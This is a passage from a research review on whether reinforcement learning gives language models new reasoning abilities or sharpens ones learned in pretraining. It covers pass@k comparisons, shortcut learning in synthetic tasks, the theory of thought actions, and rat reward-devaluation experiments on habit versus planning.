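That last change may not have been a sudden discovery. At about step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and they report that this made both accuracy and length jump. The higher limit may explain some of the increase in "wait". Longer answers would also contain more of the ten words, which include "but" and "however", even if the model checked its work no more often per page.

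### Reflection before reinforcement learning

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the behaviour was new by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions with DeepSeek's prompt. Some of its answers already contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they examined also reflected on their work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often, but Liu and colleagues found that more reflection didn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

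Liu and colleagues also argue that GRPO may have lengthened the answers. The version they analysed divides each answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage and one is four times as long, each token in the longer answer receives a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing longer and the model reasoned just as well. A model's answers can therefore get longer without its deliberation improving.

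The base model probably learned to reflect from its training text, before RL began. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so it included many examples of reasoning written out step by step. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek hadn't added these deliberately.

Researchers at Essential AI looked for reflection during pretraining in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They gave each checkpoint questions with a written solution that contained a deliberate error, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. Across six sets of questions, the model recovered from at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. One continuation, "Wait, we forgot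 the cow!", came from a 7-billion-weight checkpoint trained on 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual training text.

One recovery is weak evidence, so the trend is more informative. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. The models were worse at correcting their own mistakes, which they did at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. This test was harder partly because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. On one programming task, the models learned to point out their mistakes before they could fix them.

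These checkpoints are direct evidence that some ability to check and correct written reasoning develops during pretraining, well before RL. But the trend reflects both larger models and longer training, and the researchers didn't test which heuristics the models relied on before they could correct errors.

### Habits that predict improvement

Some base models check their work much more than others, and this affects how much they gain from RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models scored low at first, but after the same training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

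Before RL, Qwen already checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on written examples of them before starting RL. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Training on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement.

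When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

This experiment is unusually strong evidence that one ability is built on another, because the researchers added the earlier behaviour and measured its effect on later learning. But it covers only one game and two small models. Checking and backtracking are also already parts of deliberate reasoning, not heuristics for guessing the answer, so RL improved a skill that the model had in a weak form.

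### What many attempts reveal

If the base model can already reason its way to an answer but rarely does, it should succeed when it has many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises the chance to 80% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each one, while the RL model can solve only the first.

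Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one of their own training runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL models could solve.

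Other results suggest that much of the ability was already there. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after RL but not before, when it always chose its most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains from RL on a single problem, which could hardly have taught the model much mathematics.

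A model given many attempts also has more chances to guess the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is correct too. By that measure, a 32-billion-weight RL model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on an easier benchmark and for 5 of 6 on the AIME. Six problems are too few to show whether guessing explains the base model's results in hard mathematics. But guessing can't explain why base models also catch up in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

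### Learning when to reason

A base model that can carry out the steps of an argument may still fail to use the right step at the right time. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this by steering base models. They sorted sentences from a trained reasoning model into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a direction that produced that behaviour when added to the base model's activations.

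The base model then wrote the solution. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to decide which type of step should come next, and the program added the matching direction. For models trained by RL, this steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on mathematics tests, although it was applied to only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, it closed only about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

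They call the rule for when to use each step a heuristic. If they are right, the usual order is partly reversed, since pretraining supplies the steps of deliberate reasoning and RL then adds heuristics for using them. But the rule may not be simple. The classifier uses activations from the fully trained reasoning model, which may already have done complicated computation to determine that a check was due.

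In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues locate the gain more precisely. They had a 4-billion-weight base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and inserted the RL model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

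The RL model supplied only 4% of the tokens, but these solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so it made about 250 choices in each, and every choice affected what came after it. When the researchers instead inserted the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the benefit depended largely on what the RL model had learned to choose. Still, the base model wrote the other 96% of the text, and it couldn't have done so well if it had lacked most of the necessary steps.

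### Problems the starting model never solved

The strongest case for new abilities comes from problems that a model couldn't solve before RL. ProRL, a project from May 2025, trained a model with RL for much longer than usual to see whether it would begin to solve such problems. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model began to solve some difficult programming tasks and some tasks unlike its training problems, but stopped improving on others.

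*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model on types of programming problem that it never solved before training, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce. The researchers first rewarded the model for each test its program passed, so that partly correct programs earned some credit, and then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the problems. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and by the end it solved nearly all of them. Much as in the juice story, small successes brought the learner to a point where reward could teach it the full strategy.

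Of the 2026 studies that found evidence of new abilities, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues most directly. A model may lose some solutions when it trains too long on problems it can already solve, which can hide new abilities in the overall pass@256. The researchers therefore retested only problems the base model had failed to solve, and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

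Sampling can't prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. The overall rise in pass@256 is harder to dismiss, because the researchers measured it without selecting problems that the base model had failed.

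When RL begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the researchers trained the same checkpoint on worked solutions first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show everything a base model can do, since some base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed hundreds to match their RL-trained versions.

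Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, provides the broadest recent evidence on the other side. He compared 20 published RL models with the models they had started from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from completing more answers within the token limit, and reliability is the part that comes from getting more of the completed answers right. Reach is the points the RL model gains on problems its starting model failed in all eight attempts, minus the points the starting model scores on problems the RL model failed in all eight. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed only about five of these gains.

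Yang's sample included ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL. On physics problems with the 8,000-token limit used in its training, all of ProRL v2's gain came from finishing more answers within the limit. Yang also selected problems on which the RL models had finished more often and scored higher under a 4,000-token limit. The RL models got 68% of these right, and their starting models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models got 80%.

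Yang's models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning before the RL he studied, so his results don't show what RL does to a model fresh from pretraining. Reach is also a net figure, so it can stay flat when a model gains new solutions but loses as many old ones. Even so, the results give good reason to doubt that RL often adds much new ability in practice.

Overall, the evidence suggests that RL mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, though it can also teach a model to solve new problems, especially when researchers design the training for that purpose. Most of these experiments used much smaller models than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so it is uncertain how much of its gain came from new abilities. The experiments are also a poor guide to what the best models can do now. In *PlanBench-V* (2026), a test of reasoning about spatial planning maps, even a lightweight 2026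 model scored higher than the best model tested in 2025.

### Deliberation inherited from text

If base models can already deliberate, then pretraining supplies both a habit of answering quickly and a weaker tendency to work problems through, and RL strengthens the second. The shift from pretraining to RL is therefore not a shift from heuristics to planning. The juice story still explains how reward strengthens a behaviour, but the behaviour in this case is already a form of deliberation rather than a reflex.

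The base model learned that deliberation from text in which people wrote out proofs, corrected their mistakes and explained their decisions. Schmied describes the same learning by imitation in people, but language models have far more written examples to copy than any person does. DeepSeek-V3-Base may also have copied some of its reasoning indirectly from other AI models.

Copying written reasoning can also give a model a working method. If the model writes the carrying step before the answer, that step becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use the method by imitating its description. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its schoolbook explanation of 36 + 59 after the answer, so the explanation couldn't affect the result.

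Heuristics could still come first within pretraining. Language models learn the frequencies of single words and word pairs long before they can correct an error in a solution. But then heuristics and planning would both develop during pretraining, without needing RL to turn one into the other.

The programming experiment with partial rewards suggests that RL creates new reasoning abilities. If it does, the argument that reward builds complex abilities from simpler ones becomes stronger, and researchers would then need to find out what the new strategy was built from. A model whose program passes some of the tests may be using a crude heuristic, or it may have correctly worked out part of the solution.

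### Can a model reflect out of habit?

Written reasoning isn't always planning. A model that simplifies an equation line by line may be following a procedure, like the small transformer that traces a chain of variables. In Countdown, a model plans when it works backwards from the target to find which number is needed next. It also plans, in a basic way, when it writes out a combination, calculates the result and rejects it if it misses the target.

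Reflection can become a routine as well. A model may write "wait" because training made the word likely at that point in a solution, whether or not there is anything to reconsider. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on solutions with one to six reflections. The models trained on six wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution than those trained on one. They were also more accurate, so the routine was useful, but the amount of reflection came from the examples.

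RL can also remove such routines. When Yang trained an 8-billion-weight model on physics, its use of words such as "wait" and "actually" fell by half, but its accuracy didn't change on the problems it finished both before and after training. Many of those words had apparently marked hesitation rather than useful checks. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also caution against reading too much into the conversational reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which they developed from R1-Zero. They attribute that style mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", because they had trained the model on examples written to sound that way.

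But some reflection does depend on what the model has found. Zhang and colleagues tried inserting words such as "Wait" according to fixed rules, and this didn't reproduce the benefit of the RL model's later choices. In the pretraining study, Essential AI found that accuracy after "Wait," was close to

e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is how often the model went on to identify an error, B is its accuracy when the researchers wrote "Wait, I made a mistake" for it, and A is its accuracy with no such prompt and no mention of an error. The word "Wait" helped mainly when the model then named a mistake.

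All the solutions in that study contained errors, so it did not test whether the models also reflect on correct solutions. Researchers could give a model pairs of solutions that are identical except that one contains an error. If the model reflects equally often on both, it probably reflects out of habit. If it reflects mostly on the one with the error, its reflection depends on the content it has checked.

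## What reinforcement learning improves first: step-by-step skill or strategy

Comparing a model before and after RL shows what changed, but not in what order. Two groups of researchers have tracked the order of changes during RL. One studied models solving ordinary mathematics problems, where it is hard to tell which words express a strategy. The other designed a task in which a program can classify every step.

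### Sorting words into strategy and execution

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tracked eight models during RL. They wanted to separate "planning tokens", words that set the direction of a solution (such as "let's try a different approach"), from "execution tokens", words that carry it out (such as a calculation).

To find the planning tokens, a program collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. It then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. The method assumes that strategic phrases are useful in many problems, while the details of a calculation are not. Every token inside the kept phrases counts as a planning token, and all others count as execution tokens.

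Wang and colleagues measured variety with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each option. If a model uses four strategic phrases equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. The researchers calculated entropy in two ways. Token entropy measures how unsure the model is about its next token, while semantic entropy measures how evenly it spreads its use over the strategic phrases. A model can be nearly certain of each next token and still use many different strategies across a set of problems.

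Early in training, the models' confidence in execution tokens rose quickly, then levelled off. In the Qwen models, semantic entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and solution length. The text after any given strategic phrase didn't become more varied. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL has two overlapping phases, in which models first learn to carry out steps reliably, then improve mainly by exploring strategies.

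Not every model followed this pattern. In four models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek's reasoning models, the variety of strategic phrases grew from the start. The researchers suggest that strong models already have the basic skills. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B became more confident in its steps but never explored strategies, and its performance stalled and then declined.

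### How far the result depends on the phrase list

The published list of strategic phrases includes "the key insight is" and "let's backtrack", but also "so", "but", "now" and "## step". Wang and colleagues give "so we add 5 to both sides" as an example of an ordinary procedural step, yet a program that matched the list literally would count the word "so" as planning.

Removing a random 30% of the phrases from the list didn't change the semantic entropy curves, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual phrases. But the remaining 70% contains the same mixture of strategies and connecting words, so this test can't show that the curves measure strategy. Longer solutions can also contain a wider range of phrases, which may account for some of the increase in entropy.

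More varied phrases don't necessarily mean better strategies either. *STRIDE* (Zhao, Dou and colleagues, 2026) examined the words where models were least certain what to write next. Many of these words expressed transitions, checks or doubts, and the ones that appeared in both right and wrong solutions were about equally common in each.

Wang and colleagues also tested their account by increasing each planning token's advantage by 20% of its magnitude during training, which gives the token more credit in a right answer and less blame in a wrong one. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests from 44.6% with ordinary GRPO to 48.7%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the method on different training problems, the same model improved from 45.3% to 47.1%, and two other models gained only about 0.4 points. Emphasising these tokens may help, but the gains are too small and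 uneven to establish what the tokens do.

Classifying the models' mistakes provides separate evidence, because it doesn't require the phrase list. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in failed solutions, and strategy errors fell more during RL than other errors did. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*. They used a language model to check whether each solution by small Qwen2.5 models included all the key steps of a reference solution, and then whether it carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, usually had a suitable plan, and RL mainly improved how well the models carried out their plans.

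The two findings may both be right. Qin and colleagues used high-school problems that mostly have one standard solution of three or four steps, so there was little strategy left to learn. They expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. They also defined a plan as the right sequence of steps. Wang and colleagues instead counted phrases that steer the reasoning, but a model can write "let's try a different approach" without representing where that approach will lead.

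Even if the two phases are real, they are a poor match for learning heuristics first and planning later. Carrying out a calculation correctly is a skill rather than a heuristic, and the models had already seen both calculation and strategy in pretraining. The study supports the narrower claim that some models become reliable at individual steps before RL broadens the ways they combine those steps.

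### A task in which every step can be checked

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses an artificial language with known rules, so phrases don't need to be interpreted. The language has 20 letters, and each letter can expand into one or more strings of two to six letters. No two rules produce the same string, so each string contracts back to only one letter.

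Suppose the rules allow "ae" to contract to "c", and "bc" to contract to "a". A model can then shorten "bae" in two steps:

bae → bc → a

If a model writes bae → a directly, it has merged two rules into one valid step, which the researchers call a macro. A model can also apply rules to separate parts of a word in one parallel step. For example, if "dff" contracts to "b", it can turn "dffae" into "bc". Any other step that skips the basic rules is invalid, and a program can detect it.

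Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions. Each step applied one rule, so the pretraining data contained no macros. In the RL stage, the model received a long word and had to contract it to the single letter the researchers had generated it from. The model earned a reward if it used the right format and ended with the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules.

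The model could write only 256 tokens. A solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within this limit at level 1, but was one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on new problems from all five levels.

### From single rules to shortcuts

In the early successful solutions, the model mostly applied one rule at a time. Its use of macros began to increase around iteration 5,000, and macros outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end it had built up a stock of reliable shortcuts, and most of the macros it used had already appeared in its solutions at earlier checkpoints.

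Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 test problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The pass@k dispute is mainly about whether RL only makes existing solutions more likely, and this result is evidence that it does more.

The comparison somewhat overstates what the shortcuts added. Before RL, the model solved only 10 of the 16 level 1 problems in 1,024 attempts, even though these needed no shortcuts. It had been trained on chains of random steps, so during RL it also had to learn to keep contracting until one letter was left.

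Whether a model developed macros during RL depended on how much it had practised several contractions in a row during pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favoured contractions. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction, for example, the contraction had a one in four chance without weighting and a four in seven chance at the standard setting. Models pretrained with little or no weighting never reliably developed macros during RL. Another model saw many more contractions, but fewer in a row, and did little better.

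This experiment is stronger evidence that one ability develops from another than the variable-tracing study, because the researchers changed the earlier ability and the later one failed to develop. But the earlier ability consisted of correct rules, so the experiment doesn't show that a general method develops from heuristics.

### Why failed attempts help

Rejection fine-tuning is a simpler way to learn from reward: it keeps the model's successful answers and trains the model to imitate them. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared it on the same problems with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but its gains then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving the model, especially on the hardest problems.

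The difference comes from the failed answers, which imitation throws away. Suppose the model writes G answers to a problem, and n of them are right. If a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones, GRPO makes that step more likely when the following difference is positive and less likely when it is negative:

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

For example, two of four answers might be right, with an invalid step appearing in one right answer and both wrong ones. The share of right answers containing the step minus the share of wrong answers containing it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Imitation copies every step of both right answers, including the invalid one.

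The formula leaves out parts of GRPO, such as its limits on the size of each update, but the results fit it. Imitation and GRPO both led the model to try many steps that skipped the basic rules. Most of these steps were invalid with imitation, while a growing share were valid macros and parallel steps with GRPO. GRPO's advantage therefore came from selecting better among new steps, not from trying more of them.

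### Shortcuts in Qwen3-4B

A macro in the artificial language is a fixed string, so the small model could have memorised each one separately. To see whether a language model would learn more general shortcuts, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. One circuit combines A with B ⊕ B, where ⊕ is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is always false, so the circuit simplifies in two steps:

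A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) → A ⊕ false → A

A macro goes straight to A. The researchers replaced the names of the logical operations with meaningless tokens and taught the model what these did through examples that removed one operation at a time. They then used GRPO, rewarding only the right final answer and setting a limit of 128 tokens.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit, but few that needed shortcuts, even with 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels within 16 attempts. All of these solutions contained a valid macro. This is better evidence than the artificial-language result that RL added something new, because the model could already do the basic task.

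The model applied the two main kinds of macro correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were relevant, with different variable names each time. It also correctly used a related macro that training had never required in 7 of 9 circuits. But in the 11 circuits where it would have helped to simplify "(X and Y) or X" to X, a shortcut with a different structure, the model never did so. RL had taught it a family of shortcuts that all remove a part with a constant value, but not how to simplify circuits in general.

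### Practice that turns steps into routines

The model in the artificial language starts by writing out every step and ends by doing several at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare these combined steps, called macros, to the chunks that psychologists have studied in chess players, who learn to treat familiar groups of pieces as units.

Comparing this to deliberate action becoming routine, the usual order in animal studies, requires a further inference. The researchers didn't test whether the model chose its early steps with the final letter in mind, so those steps may not have been deliberate. They also didn't change the value of the result to see whether the macros were habits. And unlike heuristics, macros are always correct.

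The shortcuts also let the model solve problems that it couldn't finish before, so compressing familiar steps can extend what a planner can do as well as replace planning.

Different length limits may explain why the two studies seem to reach different conclusions. Abdulsalam and colleagues allowed only 128 or 256 tokens, so the model had to merge steps to earn a reward on harder problems. Wang and colleagues allowed at least 16,000 tokens, and their models wrote longer solutions with more changes of approach. Repeating the artificial-language training with a much higher limit would show whether the model still develops macros.

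### When reward alone produces thinking

Reward can strengthen written reasoning only if the reasoning improves what the model does next. Hanna and Corrado (2025) formalize this condition in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* by adding "thought actions" to the standard mathematical description of an agent. A thought action earns no reward and changes nothing in the world, but it changes the agent's internal state, which may change how it acts.

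Suppose an agent is in situation s and internal state τ, and a thought would move it to internal state τ′. Training that improves the agent's choices will favour the thought only if

γV(s,τ′) > Q(s,τ,a) for every ordinary action a

Here Q is the value of taking an action now, and V is the value of following the agent's current policy after the thought. Thinking delays the reward, so the discount γ reduces the reward's value. If γ is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 0.5, and the agent would earn 0.8 after a thought, then thinking is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and training makes thinking more likely. If the agent would act the same way in both internal states, thinking only delays the reward.

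Thinking therefore depends on the agent already having, when RL begins, some better behaviour that a thought can bring out. This fits the evidence that RL mainly teaches base models when to use steps they can already perform.

The same theory predicts that thinking eventually disappears. Once training has taught the agent to take the better action immediately, thinking only delays the reward. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with an agent in a corridor of ten squares, which initially walks away from the goal in one internal state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks by switching its internal state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer needs to switch when it is near the goal, and after ten it never switches.

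This prediction assumes that the agent can learn the best action for every situation. A language model can't store the answer to every mathematics problem, so it may always need to work some of them out. Even in simple settings, thinking may not disappear. Hanna and Corrado pretrained a small transformer to walk to whichever of two grid corners matched a letter it had written, then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. It learned to write the letter for the first corner and walk there, then do the same for the second. Thoughts fell from about 30% of its actions to about 15%, roughly the share needed for one letter per corner.

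Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition by giving 11 of them sums of five four-digit numbers. Adding the correct intermediate totals to the prompt raised accuracy in every model, in one case from 5% to 96%, but it also left the models only one addition to do. The test shows that good intermediate steps help, but not whether these models would have written them on their own.

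Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show that easy problems matter too. In their task, a model has to find the end of a chain of connected points by writing one point at a time, and it earns a reward only for reaching the right end. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain step by step if it starts with a slight preference for moving forward and enough of its training problems begin near the end. If every problem begins far from the end, the transformer barely changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the chain's length.

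They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve systems of equations. Training only on the hardest problems gave 52.9% accuracy on such problems, while training on a mixture of easy and hard ones gave 96.2%. Leaving the hardest third of the levels out of the mixture still gave 91.6%. This resembles Turner and Pope's story, in which the baby also needs easy successes. But the easy equations required a shorter version of the same method, so this is evidence for learning from easy problems first, not for learning heuristics first.

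### Learning when to plan

Planning too often can also make an agent worse. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A large Llama model did best when it wrote a new plan every few moves and worse when it planned before every move, perhaps because it kept changing course.

Paglieri and colleagues then trained a smaller Llama model with RL. When prompted to choose when to plan, it did worse than a copy that never wrote plans. They then tried training both copies on 1,024 games played by the larger model before RL, keeping the written plans for one copy and removing them for the other. This time, the copy that had seen plans learned faster and reached harder goals. This model learned to plan usefully from imitation followed by reward but not from reward alone, much as Schmied's account of people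 would suggest.

When the researchers penalised the length of written plans, the trained model wrote less planning but did almost as well. The researchers suggest that the model had begun to plan internally. It could also have learned routines that made planning unnecessary, and its scores would look the same either way. Researchers would have to look for planning in its activations to tell which had happened.

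*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) describes a system in which it is easy to see routine replace planning. The system, which isn't a language model, combines a search program that plans with a group of neural networks that react immediately. A controller learns through reward when to use each. Planning takes time, so the controller does better by skipping it when the networks are good enough.

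In one experiment, the networks learned by imitating the search program's moves. As they improved, the controller used the search program less, until it relied entirely on the networks in all three test environments, including a simple version of Sokoban. Labiosa and Hanna supplied both the search program and an accurate model of each environment, so the experiment can't show how planning begins. It does show that an agent that can already plan may end up acting from routine when planning carries a penalty and the same kinds of problem recur.

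## Rats, people and language-model agents when a reward loses its value

Labiosa and Hanna's system moved from planning to routine as its networks improved, and psychology textbooks describe a similar change in rats, from goal-directed action to habit. Most of the evidence for this order comes from outcome devaluation experiments, in which researchers test whether an animal keeps working for something it no longer wants.

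### A rat, a lever and a food pellet

In the experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then give the rat the same pellets in its home cage and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few rounds, the rat avoids the pellets. Some researchers instead let the rat eat until it is full. The home cage has no lever, so the rat can't learn there that pressing leads to something it no longer wants.

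Next the researchers put the rat back with the lever, which now delivers nothing. A rat that presses to get pellets should press less than it would if it still wanted them, while a rat that presses out of habit should press just as much.

The lever must deliver no pellets during the test. Otherwise, even a rat pressing purely out of habit would taste a pellet it disliked and press less the next time. Without pellets, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

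The equations for the two drivers make the same prediction. Suppose a press always brings a pellet, and a pellet is worth 1. An agent that relies on stored answers finishes training with Q(press) close to 1. The illness lowers R(pellet) to 0, but the agent corrects Q(press) only after a press, so that number is still about 1 when the test begins. A planner calculates

Q(press) = T(pellet|press) × R(pellet) = 1 × 0 = 0

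and has no reason to press. Computer scientists call the stored-answer method model-free control and the planner's method model-based control. Many psychologists treat the two as mathematical versions of habit and goal-directed action.

Any rat presses a lever less once the pellets stop, and illness might reduce pressing for reasons unrelated to the food's value, so the experiment needs a control group. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a test with no food available, the first group pressed less than the control group. Both groups had learned to dislike a food they had eaten during training, and a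 later test showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must come from what the rats knew about the lever.

In a 1982 study by Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing. This is the classic evidence that actions start out goal-directed and later become habits.

Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal plans, because an agent that uses the successor representation, which Carvalho and colleagues survey, would pass it too. If M(s,s′) is how often the agent can expect to be in situation s′ after s, with later visits counting for less, it calculates the value of being in s as

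V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) × R(s′)

When R(pellet) drops to zero, the value of a press drops too, without the agent running a model of the world forward. Devaluation therefore distinguishes habits from outcome-dependent actions, but some outcome-dependent actions don't involve planning.

### Why planning might come first in a new task

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the change in rats occurs because the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A planner can learn from a few presses that the lever brings food and immediately combine this with what it already knows about food. A stored number changes slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q(press) would reach only 0.41 after five rewarded presses and 0.88 after twenty. Learning takes even longer when several steps separate an action from its reward.

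With enough practice, the stored number becomes accurate. Planning still requires simulating each step, which can introduce errors, so the brain should eventually rely more on the stored number. If this explanation is right, planning should also last longer in tasks with several actions and outcomes, because there are more numbers to learn.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that learners need heuristics before they can plan, because the two arguments start from different learners. Daw and his co-authors start with an animal that can already plan and ask when planning gives the better answer. The baby in Turner and Pope's story can't yet use its model of the room to choose an action, and the question is how it acquires that ability. An adult rat can already plan, so its first hours with a lever show how it uses that ability rather than how it acquired it.

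### Rats that don't follow the textbook

How soon rats form habits depends on the reward schedule as well as the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, a rat gets food after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food. On an interval schedule, it gets food for the first press after a certain time, and extra presses bring little more. Interval schedules tend to produce habits sooner. One explanation is that rats learn that pressing produces food by noticing that they get more when they press more. In some experiments with ratio schedules, rats have stayed goal-directed even after long training.

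The rate of reward may also matter. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats had access to two levers in turn, each earning a different food on an interval schedule. After extensive training, they still responded to devaluation if food became available about every 90 seconds, but not if it became available about every 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule had also received more food, so the rate alone may not explain the difference.

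Choice can prevent a habit from forming. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which rats that learned to choose between two responses remained goal-directed even after extensive training. This fits the prediction about more complicated tasks. The original demonstrations of habit used one response and one food, so the textbook order depends on an unusually simple situation.

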